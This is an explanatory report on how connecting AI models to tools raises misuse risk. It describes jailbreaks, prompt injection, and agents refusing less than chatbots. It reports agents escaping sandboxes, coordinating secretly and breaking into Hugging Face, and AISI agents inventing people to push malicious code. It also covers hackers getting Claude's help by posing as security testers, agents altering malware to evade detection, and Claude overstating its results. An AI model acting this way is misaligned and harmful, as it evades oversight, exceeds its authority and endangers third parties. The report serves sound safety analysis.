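# Connecting a powerful AI system to the outside world, and the risk that malicious people will misuse it

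## The argument and its terms

An AI model like those behind ChatGPT or Claude takes in text or images and produces text. Developers can connect such a model to other software, so that its output runs a web search, starts a program, sends an email or pays a bill. Companies sell connected models because they get work done. Many AI safety researchers are worried because they expect people with harmful aims to use these connections too, and expect a model that can act to help those people more than one that can only advise. Their argument combines claims about what the models can do, what people want and how well defences work, and a reader can accept some of these claims and doubt others.

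### A model that answers and an agent that acts

A woman who wants to fly to Lisbon for a long weekend asks a chatbot for a plan. It tells her which airlines fly the route, which districts to stay in, and what a fair price would be. She then makes the bookings herself. On the airline's site she finds that the cheap fare has gone, picks another flight, types in her passport number and pays, then starts again with the hotel. If the advice was bad, she has several chances to notice before she pays for anything.

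With an agent, she writes one sentence asking it to book the trip for under 600 euros. The model now has tools, which are programs or services it can call: a flight search, a browser, her calendar and her saved card. It writes a request to the flight search. The software around the model (the agent framework) runs the search and returns the results to the model, which reads them and writes its next request. This repeats until the booking goes through or the model stops trying. The cheap fare still disappears halfway through, but this time the model chooses the replacement. In this report, "agent" just means a model running in a loop in which it calls tools, reads the results and decides what to do next.

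Connecting a model to outside tools changes its affordances, which are the things it can do because of the tools and permissions someone has given it, as distinct from its skill. The model itself can stay exactly the same. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang (2026) write in *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* that the same text can be harmless in an isolated chatbot and dangerous in an agent with permission to write to a database. They apply this to jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to break its developer's rules. A jailbreak yields forbidden text in a chatbot without tools, but in a connected agent it can become a command to send or run something.

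A model may also comply more readily with harmful requests when it runs as an agent. Citing several earlier studies, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) notes that agents often comply with such requests more than the same underlying models do as chatbots. Axios' *Claude could be misused for "heinous crimes," Anthropic warns* (2026) reports that Anthropic, the developer of Claude, found that Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 showed "elevated susceptibility to harmful misuse" in certain settings where they operated a computer, and that they sometimes knowingly gave small amounts of help towards chemical weapons. That help falls far short of producing a weapon, but the finding suggests that a model that refuses a request in conversation may not refuse it when operating a computer.

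### How connection became normal

Some theorists once proposed keeping a very powerful AI sealed off. Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom's *Thinking inside the box* (2012) examined an "Oracle AI", which does nothing in the world except answer questions. Armstrong's companion paper, *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*, judged oracles safer than AIs that act, but granted that owners might still use them "in selfish or destructive ways". It gave more weight to the risk that the AI would persuade its keepers to let it out. Developers have since connected AI to the outside world without such persuasion. In March 2023, OpenAI's *ChatGPT plugins* (2023) introduced add-ons that let ChatGPT call outside services, including the travel sites Expedia and KAYAK. A month later, the physicist Max Tegmark's *The 'Don't Look Up' Thinking That Could Doom Us With AI* (2023) listed things that earlier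 advice had warned against doing with powerful AI, including "Don't connect it to the internet". A newsletter post, *Four Don’t Dos That We Already Did With AI*, found that every item on the list had already been done. In October 2024, Anthropic's *Introducing computer use, a new Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and Claude 3.5 Haiku* (2024) presented a model that could operate software made for people by looking at a screen, moving a cursor, clicking and typing. It was clumsy, scoring 14.9% on a test where humans generally score 70 to 75%. Agents came into general use during 2025 and 2026. Anthropic's *Best practices for computer and browser use with Claude* treats them as a way to do "real work" such as building software, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* notes the popularity of OpenClaw, an open-source agent framework, and the security problems that came with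 it.

Both companies wrote about misuse on launch day. OpenAI explained that a language model on its own can only "emit text", and that another process has to carry out any instructions in that text. Plugins supplied that process, and OpenAI said they brought "significant new risks". Its testers had found that plugins released without safeguards could send fraudulent and spam emails or bypass safety restrictions. OpenAI therefore limited what the first connections could do. Its browser could fetch pages but not submit forms, and code the model wrote ran in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment, without internet access.

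Anthropic expected computer use to open a "new vector" for spam, misinformation and fraud. *Developing a computer use model*, a companion post, said that the feature mainly makes it easier for a model to apply skills it already has, and adds little to the skills themselves. The company was therefore concerned chiefly with present-day harms. It added that computer use might worsen catastrophic risks in later, stronger models, and gave this as a reason to release the feature early, so that it could address problems while the stakes were low. This was a reasonable argument for connecting a weak model in 2024, but it doesn't apply to connecting a strong one.

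### Misuse and accident

OpenAI's plugin announcement distinguished "bad actors" who would use the tools to defraud or abuse others from mistaken or misaligned actions by the model itself. This division has since become standard, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) covers "risks from malicious use" and "risks from malfunctions" in separate chapters. Misuse is harm that a person intentionally causes with an AI system. An accident is harm that nobody intended, including harm an agent causes while pursuing an innocent task by means its user never wanted.

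Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* describes an Australian man who asked his AI assistant to move him up the waitlist for a fitness class. The agent discovered that the booking system let one user cancel another's reservation, and it removed a stranger from the list. The man benefited, but he had not asked for this. If he had told the agent to get rid of whoever was ahead of him, the same actions would have been misuse. Whether such a case counts as misuse depends on what the person wanted, which may not be clear from a log of the agent's actions.

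Misuse also includes cases where the agent's owner is innocent and someone else intends the harm. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) distinguishes attackers who run their own agents from attackers who hijack other people's, for instance to reach sensitive information those agents can access. One way to hijack an agent is prompt injection, in which the attacker hides instructions in a web page or an image and the agent follows them when it reads them. Anthropic's developer documentation, *Computer use tool*, warns that Claude sometimes follows commands in such content even when they conflict with the user's instructions.

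### The break-in at Hugging Face

The hardest case for this distinction so far came in July 2026, when OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The fullest account is OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), published with a longer technical report.

OpenAI was testing several models' hacking ability on an evaluation called ExploitGym. In each task, an agent must exploit a weakness in a piece of software and retrieve a hidden answer. To measure full ability, OpenAI ran the models with reduced safeguards, inside sandboxes that were supposed to have no open route to the internet. Some of the tasks may have had no solution. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and 93% of the tasks that came up in the agents' exchanges were among those 198.

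Agents that OpenAI meant to keep separate had unexpectedly begun leaving notes for one another in an internal software store, using it as a message board. From 8 July they found a way onto the internet. They guessed that Hugging Face might hold answers to their tasks and collected user credentials that had been publicly exposed. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into parts of the company's production systems and ran their own code on dozens of its servers. An internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release carried out most of this activity.

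Nobody had asked the agents to do any of this. In its technical report, OpenAI called the actions "unintended", a by-product of attempts to solve the test. Adrien Carreira, who helped write the account by Hugging Face, the victim, similarly said that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" (Fortune, 2026). One agent noted in its written reasoning that attacking an outside company was "arguably unauthorized", and then weighed that against its goal. OpenAI found that most of the agents already had the hidden answer, so they had no need to continue even to cheat, but many carried on because they wrongly believed the grader would also check how they had got it.

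So the incident was an accident, though people made mistakes that let it grow. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed several signs or failed to act on them. On 27 June, for example, responders traced an alert to the evaluation and its improvised message board, and the on-call staff advised that the run did not have to be stopped. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, notes that OpenAI learned it was responsible when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials and heard that Hugging Face had already done so. Such carelessness may deserve blame, but it isn't intent. However, much of this account relies on what OpenAI has said about its own failure. Two outside research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, published a 91-page analysis, but OpenAI had asked them to look only at 7 to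 13 July, according to Fortune (2026).

An accident is relevant to misuse because the same skill and persistence would be just as useful to someone who wanted a break-in. Michael Dalton, an OpenAI researcher, drew that conclusion at the Black Hat security conference in August, where he said that attackers would "intentionally deploy, optimize, weaponize, and use offensive agent collectives" of the kind OpenAI had just described, Axios reported. In its technical report, OpenAI called such attacks a credible near-term threat and said it expected them to be more sophisticated than this incident.

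There are reasons to discount this forecast somewhat. The agents ran without the safeguards on OpenAI's public products, and some could use far more computing power than those products allow. They also got in one another's way and drifted from their assigned tasks, whereas an attacker needs agents that stick to the plan. OpenAI found in later tests that its production setup could cut the agents' tendency to compromise outside systems more than a hundredfold. But that figure measures how often agents stray when nobody wants them to. An attacker who asks for the intrusion is a different problem, and one who runs a private copy of some other model can leave out the protective setup altogether. OpenAI expects many outside models, including open-source ones, to reach comparable capabilities soon.

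### Five premises

The case for worrying about misuse of connected AI can now be set down in full:

1. The system has capabilities that could do serious harm.
2. Connecting it to the outside world turns those capabilities into acts, with less human work.
3. Some people want to cause such harm.
4. Some of those people will be able to use the system.
5. Defences will not stop them all.

If all five premises hold, then connecting a powerful AI system makes it more likely that somebody will do serious harm with it. Any weak premise weakens this conclusion, and the conclusion can be doubtful even when each premise is plausible. As an illustration, if a reader gives each premise a 90% chance of being true, given the ones before it, the chance that all five are true is about 59%. At 80% each, it is about 33%. A false premise doesn't remove the danger, however. If the second is false, for instance,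 a bad actor can still take a chatbot's advice and do the work by hand, and the connection has made little difference.

The premises must all be true of the same "such harm", and it is easy to switch between harms without noticing. Plenty of people want to steal money, but few want to kill millions. An argument that takes its dangerous capabilities from weapons research and its willing attackers from online fraud therefore establishes nothing about either harm. The fifth premise also depends on which harm is meant. Some fraud always gets through, so the amount matters, but with a weapon that could kill a city, one success is too many. This is why the most extreme attacker, the figure in what the computer scientist Stuart Russell calls the "Dr. Evil" problem, gets more attention in the debate than the number of such people would warrant.

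The Hugging Face incident is strong evidence for the first two premises where the harm is computer intrusion, because the agents had the skill and used it without anyone directing them. It is no evidence for the third premise. It shows little about the fourth, since outsiders had no access to the model that did most of the damage. It is a single example for the fifth, in which one company's controls failed over several weeks during a test for which it had deliberately switched some of them off.

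Four of the five premises would apply to any dangerous technology, such as explosives or pathogens. The second is specific to connection, and its importance depends on how much work people previously had to do to carry out a plan. Arranging the trip to Lisbon took an afternoon of typing, while a break-in can take weeks of skilled work. Much of the work of making a physical weapon happens at a bench, where a browser and a saved card are of limited use.

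## What a connection to the outside world adds

A model produces only text, so the premise that a connection turns capabilities into acts depends on how the model and the software around it work together. A single exchange between them illustrates this.

### One tool call, step by step

In the Lisbon example, the developer gives the model a list of tools before the conversation starts. Each entry has the tool's name, a description of what it does, and the inputs it needs. The flight search needs a departure city, a destination and a date. When the woman asks for her trip, the model writes a tool call instead of a reply to her. The call is a short block of text in a fixed format that names the flight search and fills in the three inputs. The agent framework recognises the format and passes the inputs to the search service. The service sends back a list of flights, which the framework adds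 to the text the model is working from. The model reads all of this text, including her request and its own earlier call, and then writes another call or an answer to her.

Kim, Song and colleagues (2025) built agents this way in *When LLMs Go Online* to study attacks on personal data. They point out that the model only outputs a request to use a tool, and a separate application runs the tool.

This makes the framework a natural place for checks, such as refusing payments above a limit, keeping a log, or asking a person before it runs anything. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang list human approval, narrow permissions and sandboxing among the defences for this stage. Such checks protect an honest user from the model's mistakes and from people who try to hijack it. They do much less against an owner who intends harm, because the owner can approve the harmful steps. The remaining obstacles are the model's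 own refusals, the developer's monitoring and the target's protections, which the owner doesn't control.

### Skill, affordance and the kinds of connection

An email account lets a model send emails but doesn't make it better at writing them. Serious misuse generally requires both the skill and the means to act, though a person can supply whichever the model lacks.

Connections differ in how much of a plan they let the system finish without a person. A rough ranking looks like this:

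| Connection | What the system can do itself | What the user still has to do |
|---|---|---|
| None | Answer questions and write text | Everything outside the conversation |
| Reading the web | Find current facts about people, companies and products | Act on those facts |
| Sending messages | Contact people and respond to their replies | Anything that takes more than words |
| Running code | Operate computers and write new tools for itself | Provide the machine, and pay for what the plan needs |
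| Holding accounts and money | Buy goods and services, and hire people | Take delivery, and do work that nobody will sell |
| Operating equipment | Change physical things directly | Supply materials and fix what breaks |

The order is not strict. An agent that controls one greenhouse heater operates equipment, but it can do far less harm than an agent that runs code on a machine with open internet access. The rows also overlap. Code can send messages if the machine is online, money can buy computing power, and a persuasive message can get a person to operate equipment, so someone who grants one connection may unknowingly grant several.

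### The same model with a different connection

An experiment that kept the model fixed shows most clearly how much the software around it matters. Singer, Lucas and colleagues (2025), in *Incalmo*, studied red teaming, in which authorised testers attack a network to find its weaknesses before a criminal does. They built 40 test networks of 22 to 50 computers each, some modelled on real breaches. The attacking system had to reach at least one valuable target, such as a database or a key machine, which usually meant passing through several other computers first.

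The first tests used existing systems, in which the model writes individual commands and reads the output. Even the best of these did badly. Depending on the model and the network, between 47 and 90% of its commands were irrelevant to the goal, and many of the relevant ones contained errors. The accumulated output also cluttered the text the model had to work from.

Singer and colleagues then put a layer of software between the model and the network. The model now chooses among five broad tasks, such as scanning a network or searching a machine for information, instead of writing individual commands. Conventional programs written with expert knowledge carry out the chosen task. The layer also keeps an organised record of what the attack has found, which the model can look up. With this layer, the same model, Anthropic's Sonnet 4, succeeded in 37 of 40 networks, up from 3. Success means reaching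 at least one target in at least one of five attempts, but in 28 of the networks the new system succeeded in all five. Successful attacks took between 12 and 54 minutes and cost at most 15 dollars.

Further tests showed that both the broad tasks and the expert programs in the layer mattered. When the researchers replaced the broad tasks with a menu of small ones, all ten models they tried failed in all ten networks. When they kept the broad tasks but had a model carry them out instead of the expert programs, the system failed in all three networks tested. With the full layer, small, cheap models did better than large models without it in nine of ten networks.

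Much of the skill in this system was in the software layer, where human experts had put it. That can be somewhat reassuring, because building such a layer takes expertise. But once it is built, anyone with a copy can use it. The experiment also undermines the common reassurance that a model failed to carry out an attack in testing. A tester who had tried Sonnet 4 only with the older systems would have concluded that it couldn't attack a network of this kind, but a few months later, with better software, it could.

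The result is limited because the networks had no defenders watching them and the attacks used only publicly known flaws. The models also date from 2024 and 2025, so 3 out of 40 does not predict how a 2026 model would do without the layer.

### The same connection with different models

In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, accidentally produced roughly the opposite comparison, in which several models had the same open connection. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs of a hacking exercise on simulated networks, with seven models. AISI had given the agents internet access so that they could download tools, and had switched off the filters that the models' developers use to block hacking, as it often does to measure full ability.

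In 10 of the 122 runs, agents acted outside the exercise, on the live internet, against real people and organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, across nine of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one of its 35 runs. The five other models took none in the remaining 44 runs.

Most of the actions were part of one sustained effort. An agent tried to get malicious code accepted into a public software project, invented several people to vouch for it, and wrote to real people to try to get them to run harmful files. It also left behind accounts and instructions, which agents in later runs found and used. A human maintainer refused the code, and AISI has found no resulting real-world harm.

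AISI intended the connection for downloads, but it also let the agents send messages and open accounts without having to break out of their sandboxes. For misuse, this is the most useful lesson of the incident, because it shows how much a capable model can reach through a single general-purpose connection. The connection alone doesn't explain what happened, though, because all seven models had the same opportunity and they behaved differently.

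However, there was no attacker, and the models had their filters off, so they were not products the public could buy. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions also led the agent to believe that it could not solve the exercise without leaving its bounds, although AISI found similar behaviour in runs without that mistake. AISI is also unsure how far the agents understood that they were dealing with real people. We therefore can't infer from the incident how often a paying customer could get such help. It does show that the models had the skill and that ordinary internet access was enough for them to try.

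### How connection helps someone with harmful aims

A chatbot's instructions are only useful to a person who can follow them. Many plans fail because the person misunderstands a step, lacks patience or loses their nerve. An agent carries out the steps itself. In *AgentHarm*, Andriushchenko, Souly and colleagues (2025) tested whether models can carry out openly malicious requests. They wrote 110 tasks in 11 categories of harm, including fraud, harassment and cybercrime. Each task needed two to eight tools and had a harmless counterpart on the same subject. When OpenAI's GPT-4o did not refuse, it did about as well on the harmful tasks (90.1%) as on the harmless ones (89.9%). The tools were simulated and the tasks fairly easy, and the researchers describe their test as a measure of basic ability only. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and today's models are far stronger.

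An agent can also respond when a step fails. Someone following a chatbot's advice has to notice an error message, report it accurately and come back for more advice, whereas an agent gets the message directly and can try something else. The agent learns only within that run, since the model itself doesn't change. In one of Singer and colleagues' networks, modelled on the 2017 breach of the credit agency Equifax, the first server that the system took over was no use, and the model turned to another, which held what it needed. Models have varied a lot in how well they recover from errors. In the AgentHarm tests, the older GPT-3.5 Turbo was more likely than GPT-4o to make up an input and then fail to correct itself after the tool returned an error. Repeated attempts can also give an attacker away, because defenders may see the failures too. AISI discovered its incident when its security team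 noticed unusual traffic.

A model without a connection can draw only on its training data, which is often out of date and patchy about private individuals. Kim and colleagues measured what live information adds by comparing models with no tools, models that could search the web, and models that could also open pages and follow links. The first task was to compile the names and contact details of computer science professors at ten leading universities. With all the web tools, GPT-4o correctly identified 570 professors, and found email addresses for 95.9% of them and office addresses for 91.2%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet named more real professors without tools (795) than with them (612), but the 795 were mixed into a list of 1,384 names, so a user couldn't tell which were right. Only the version that could follow links was of any use when the targets were students, who have less of a public presence.

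The second job was to write social media posts in a professor's name. Three AI models then judged whether the professor could plausibly have written them. When the post recommended research on AI, the judges accepted 75.5% of the posts GPT-4o wrote without tools and 93.9% of those it wrote with all the tools. The gap was much wider when the post claimed that language models are highly secure against misuse, which few computer scientists would endorse. For those posts, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's acceptance rate rose from 6.1% without tools to 69.4% with all of them. AI judges are a weak substitute for people who know the professor, although they agreed with human reviewers on more than 90% of a sample.

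Kim and colleagues also had the models write deceptive emails to 60 volunteers, starting from only each person's email address. For the most effective kind of email, 28 of the volunteers (46.67%) said they would click the link. This figure calls for some caution because the volunteers saw the emails in a survey they had signed up for, and because the paper's abstract describes it as an increase in the click rate, while the introduction describes it as the share who clicked. The study used the latest models available in July 2024, so its numbers are now mostly of historical interest. The comparison between models with and without tools is likely to stay relevant for longer, because a model can't learn from its training what someone posted last week.

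Finally, an agent is cheap to copy. Each of Kim and colleagues' tasks took GPT-4o about ten seconds and cost around two cents. At that rate, 100,000 tasks would cost around 2,000 dollars and take one copy, working without a break, about eleven and a half days. A hundred copies would take less than three hours. A person doing this kind of work gets bored, needs paying and may talk to the police. Copies can also build on one another's work, as AISI's agents did with the accounts they found.

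Copying an agent helps most when a plan consists of many small, similar attempts, as fraud does. It helps less when the plan depends on one scarce thing, such as a rare material or a buyer for stolen data. The copies also make the same mistakes, so a developer that spots the pattern in one may be able to block them all.

### Whether refusals carry over

All of this assumes that the model agrees to help. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, but much of that training and testing has used conversations, so a model could learn to refuse a request in conversation and still carry it out when it is able to act.

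Andriushchenko and colleagues rewrote 76 of their agent tasks as requests that a chatbot could answer with text alone. GPT-4o refused 72.7% of the chat versions but only 50.0% of the agent versions, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 95.5% and 88.6%. All four models in the comparison refused less often as agents. But the two versions of a task were similar, not identical, and asking for a threatening message is arguably a different request from asking an agent to send one.

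Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Beyond Text*, matched the requests more closely. They wrote harmful requests set in finance, healthcare, education and law, and gave each one to a model as plain chat and again with tools available. A simple program then checked whether the model had made a forbidden call, such as requesting protected patient data. Of the requests a model had refused in chat, between 10 and 52%, depending on the model, still led to an unsafe call with tools and ordinary phrasing. All five models were openly downloadable and had 7 to 70 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. The larger ones were not consistently safer.

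Gupta and colleagues also looked inside the models for an explanation. Earlier research had found that a pattern of internal activity accompanies refusal, and they found this pattern weaker in four of the five models when tools were available. A weaker pattern also predicted unsafe calls fairly well in all five. Restoring the pattern to its strength in chat prevented only some of the unsafe calls, and it did so mostly by making the model stop calling tools at all, so the weaker pattern is only part of the cause.

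*It Lied to a Doctor to Buy Poison Ingredients* (2026), a study of agents that operate a smartphone, found a different pattern in stronger models, which often start on a harmful task and refuse partway through. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 refused 37.9% of tasks at the first step and 76% by the end. For Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, the figures were 4.4% and 14%. A long task gives a model more chances to detect the harm and refuse, and a test of only the first response misses these later refusals. But a late refusal may come after part of the damage is done, and Gemini did not refuse 86% of the tasks at any point.

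The software around the model can change these rates more than the choice of model does. In *Learning When to Act or Refuse* (2026), GPT-4o and GPT-5 went from refusing none of the harmful tasks to refusing over 90% once the framework made them reason about safety and offered refusal as an available action. The researchers were testing their own method, and the starting point of zero fits poorly with AgentHarm, where GPT-4o refused about half of the tasks without such help. But small changes also mattered in other experiments. On AgentHarm, adding one instruction to refuse malicious requests raised GPT-4o's refusal rate from 48.9% to 82.6%. Gupta and colleagues measured how often models made unsafe calls on requests they had previously refused. Safety reminders cut that rate from 25% to 3% for Google's Gemma 3, but only from 63% to 39% for the Chinese model Qwen3.

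These improvements work when the company that offers the agent also controls the framework. An attacker who connects a model to his own framework can leave the reminders out. But if he rents the model over the internet, he can't easily remove the refusals trained into it or the provider's own filters. Singer and colleagues, for example, could not test some of OpenAI's newer models because OpenAI's safeguards blocked the attacks.

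### A sealed model and a man who types

A model with no tools can still change things in the outside world if its user types every command it suggests into his own computer and pastes the results back. If a connection is any channel through which a model's output has such effects, then the user is the connection in this case.

Singer and colleagues had to enter commands by hand when they tested PentestGPT, an older system that recommends commands for a person to run. Because of the manual effort, they ran it three times instead of the usual five. It made little progress and stopped after six commands at most, so the test is a poor guide to what a more capable model could achieve with a person willing to enter its commands.

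An attacker who has to type in a sealed model's commands himself loses mainly speed and scale. In one run, the best of the older automatic systems executed 108 commands. If a person needs two minutes to enter each command and paste back the output, that run takes 3.6 hours, which a determined attacker will readily accept. Repeating it against a thousand targets would take 3,600 hours, or about two years of full-time work. Keeping a model sealed therefore protects against mass attacks much better than against a single attack on a valuable target. It gives almost no protection when the hard part of a plan is knowing what to do, because one good answer is then most of the help an attacker needs. If a plan requires laboratory work, the attacker has to do much of it by hand even with a connected model, unless the model can operate the equipment.

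Another difference is that the typist reads each step before he takes it, so he may realise he is about to do something he doesn't want to do. That matters for someone drifting into crime, though probably not for someone who has already decided to commit one.

### A model that can only read

The opposite case is a model that can look things up but can't send, buy or run anything. All of Kim and colleagues' agents were of this kind. They only searched, opened pages and followed links, but they still compiled lists of real people and wrote messages tailored to them. Such a model therefore supplies live information and leaves the user to act on it. For a deceptive email, this limit adds little safety, because researching the target takes far longer than sending the message.

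Reading a web page can also be a way of acting on the outside world. To open a page, a program has to send a request to someone else's server, and the address it requests can contain information, so a model with unrestricted web access can in effect send short messages. Some links do something as soon as anyone opens them, such as confirming a subscription. Keeping a model to reading therefore takes deliberate restrictions in the framework, as when OpenAI stopped its first browser tool from submitting forms.

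### How European law treats tools

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, treats access to tools as one factor in how dangerous a model can be. The Act places extra duties on the developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning models capable enough to cause serious harm across society. Recital 110, in the Act's explanatory preamble, lists things that influence this risk, including misuse, the model's level of autonomy and "its access to tools". It also lists dangers that deserve attention, including the effects of tool use, such as "the capacity to control physical systems and interfere with critical infrastructure".

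Unlike the EU AI Act's recitals, which have no binding force by themselves, Annex XIII is legally binding. The Act presumes that a model has the high-impact capabilities associated with systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations. The European Commission can also designate models below that threshold as posing systemic risk, but it must consider the criteria in Annex XIII. One criterion covers tests of the model's capabilities, including its autonomy and "the tools it has access to".

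This wording treats access to tools as a property of the model. That fits a company that sells a model and its tools as one product, but it fits less well when other people add the connection later. The developer of Sonnet 4 could have listed every tool it shipped with the model and still missed the layer that Singer and colleagues built.

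## How much AI agents help people who break into computers

Singer and colleagues had to write their own software layer. By autumn 2026, anyone could download frameworks that do a similar job, and criminals and spies were using them against real organisations. Published investigations of these attacks give a rough idea of how much the agents help, although most of the evidence comes from companies that sell AI or security services.

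### A comparison with an attack that never happened

The usual word for this help is "uplift", meaning how much more an attacker achieves with the AI than the same attacker would have achieved without it. If a gang would have broken into 10 companies this year by its usual methods and breaks into 40 with an AI agent, its uplift is 30 break-ins. Hackers have long had programs that scan thousands of websites or guess passwords, so the right comparison is with the same gang using its old software, which is harder to beat than a person typing every command.

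Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Anthropic treats uplift as the extra harm that AI makes possible, and assesses it by speed, scale and depth. Criminals whom Anthropic linked to the extortion group ShinyHunters were fast, going from one stolen login token to full control of a company's cloud systems in about three hours. Scale is how much an attacker can attack at once, and one of these criminals took data belonging to roughly 200 customers of a single software provider. Depth is roughly how far an attacker gets into a system and how much they can do there. Some of the criminals did not understand the systems they had entered, and left the AI to find the valuable data.

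Taking three hours counts as uplift only if the same people would have taken longer without AI. Nobody can observe that, because the attack without AI never happened. A controlled trial could measure the difference by giving AI to some attackers and not others, but nobody can run one on working criminals. Investigators instead use their judgement to estimate how many people or weeks an attack would have needed without AI.

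Anthropic and outside researchers each see only part of what happened. Anthropic can examine what people did with Claude, but not what they did with other companies' models. It chose its cases because they were notable, and warns that they are not typical misuse. Outside researchers often discover an operation because the attacker left a server open to the internet, so their findings probably overrepresent careless attackers.

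### Thirty targets and a handful of break-ins

The best-known case is a spying campaign that Anthropic detected in mid-September 2025 and attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which it labelled GTG-1002. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) reports that the group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed "a handful" of successful intrusions.

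The human operators chose the targets and set up the framework, which ran several copies of Claude at once. They got Claude to cooperate by claiming to work for security firms that were testing defences. The copies then mapped the targets' networks, found weaknesses, wrote and tested code to exploit them, tried out stolen passwords and sorted the stolen data by its value to a spy. The operators approved the move from studying the targets to breaking in, the use of stolen passwords, and the final choice of what to take.

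Anthropic estimated that the AI carried out 80 to 90% of the tactical work. In one of its two examples, the agents spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a weakness, and a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing their findings. In the other, the agents spent two to six hours extracting and analysing a database, and the person spent five to twenty minutes. In both examples, the person's time was at most a seventh of the total.

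These shares suggest a limit on how much labour the group saved. If people do 20% of the work, they can in principle run five times as many attacks in the same hours, and if they do 10%, ten times as many. This assumes that they would otherwise have done everything by hand and that the agents' work needs no extra checking. If checking adds another 10% of the original work, the tenfold gain falls to fivefold.

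Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes made them up. It claimed to have obtained passwords, but they did not work, and it presented publicly available information as an important discovery. The operators therefore had to verify its results, which Anthropic called an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

The Congressional Research Service's *Agentic Artificial Intelligence and Cyberattacks*, a briefing for the US Congress, notes that some researchers question whether the campaign was as successful or as autonomous as Anthropic reported. These doubts are hard to settle because Anthropic's report names no victims and includes none of the technical traces, such as the attackers' internet addresses, that other security teams could use to check the account. (Anthropic's 2026 report does include such traces for several groups.) Anthropic also inferred the 80 to 90% figure partly from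 the number and pace of requests, which doesn't necessarily show how much of the difficult work the AI did. The attackers relied overwhelmingly on standard, freely available hacking tools, which had automated much of this work before language models existed.

Still, the doubts are about the size of the effect. Even if the AI did only half the work, a person was choosing a target and then leaving a model to attack it for hours at a time. A well-funded state group could probably have broken into the same handful of organisations with its own staff, though this remains unclear. If so, the AI mostly saved the group labour.

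### A Russian espionage group and two students

Anthropic's 2026 report describes a second group of state-linked spies, GTG-20006, whose methods and targets fit Russian espionage. Public reporting links the group to Midnight Blizzard, Microsoft's name for a hacking operation that predates today's AI models. Anthropic identified more than 20 organisations that the group targeted, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. The group was particularly interested in military drones, and stole a complete software development kit for a drone's vision system. It also took more than 300,000 national identity records from a government technology authority in North Africa.

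The people in this operation chose each target and otherwise mostly adjusted the agents' written instructions. The agents set up the websites and servers for deceptive emails, sent the emails and watched for victims who fell for them. They also ran commands inside victims' networks and organised hundreds of gigabytes of stolen data.

AI agents most clearly helped GTG-20006 maintain its malware. When a security company learns to recognise a piece of malware, the attackers normally have to stop and rework it, and this delay is one of the main ways defenders can hinder them. GTG-20006 had agents check whether security products detected its malware and, if so, alter and rebuild it until the products no longer detected it. Anthropic concludes that capable attackers can now, "at least in theory", get round new detections faster than defenders can produce them. The qualification is needed because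 one group's success against some products does not establish the general claim. If this group really is Midnight Blizzard, it could write and repair malware long before it had AI, so the agents mainly made that work faster.

Skill may matter more for GTG-10007, a team of Chinese speakers who probably lived in Changsha. Two of them were undergraduates in computing and communications engineering. The team targeted roughly fifty organisations. It took student data from an education company, got into a retailer's live systems, and retrieved names, phone numbers and home addresses from a government agency in Southeast Asia.

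The team's agents worked around the clock, including while the team was away. Some searched security products and network equipment for unknown flaws, wrote code to exploit what they found, and tested it on copies in the team's lab. One such process produced more than a dozen possible new flaws in a month. Thirteen other agents collected military and government material from public websites on a schedule. The team built and refined these processes, read the results, and took part directly in intrusions that looked promising.

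The two students weren't beginners. One had been an intern at a Chinese security company and was interviewing for an offensive hacking job at another, and they worked in a team with shared tools and records. The case suggests that AI lets a few people with some training do the work of a much larger group, but it is weaker evidence that AI can turn beginners into spies. Claude may also have let the students do things they couldn't do before, since finding flaws in security products used to take specialists, but Anthropic doesn't report what they could do before they had Claude.

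### One operator and 1,200 websites

In October 2026, Reuters reported on a lone hacker who used AI agents to breach over 100 companies and appears to have done very little of the work. The story, which NDTV published as *How A Chinese-Speaking Hacker Used AI Agents To Breach Over 100 Companies*, draws on research by Snorre Fagerland of the security company NorForge. Fagerland was looking for exposed copies of Cairn, an open-source framework in which AI agents work on a problem together. He found about two dozen in malicious use and could watch the attackers' agents at work.

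The most active attacker wrote in Chinese. Starting on 25 September, this person used agents to attack online shops in the United States, Canada, Australia and Japan. The instructions were fewer than 100 Chinese characters long and outlined some preferred tactics. In about three weeks, the agents tried to break into more than 1,200 sites and succeeded at more than 100. Fagerland estimated that the model usage cost roughly $5,000.

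Each attempt cost a little over four dollars and roughly one in twelve succeeded, so each breach cost about 50 dollars. A successful break-in typically took around 23 hours, so 100 would take 2,300 hours, more than a year of full-time work for one person. A skilled hacker might need fewer hours per site, but would expect to earn something for that time. At an arbitrary wage of 20 dollars an hour, 23 hours would cost 460 dollars, not counting time spent on the eleven failures.

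Low costs make more targets worth attacking. When one attempt in twelve succeeds and each costs a little over four dollars, the attacks are profitable if the average breach brings in more than 50 dollars. A small shop that wasn't worth a day of a skilled criminal's time can now be worth attacking. Anthropic makes the same argument about its own cases, in which autonomy lowers the cost of an attack but leaves the possible gains largely unchanged. Many of the additional victims will therefore be less valuable to attackers than the old ones, so a tenfold rise in break-ins would cause less than a tenfold rise in harm.

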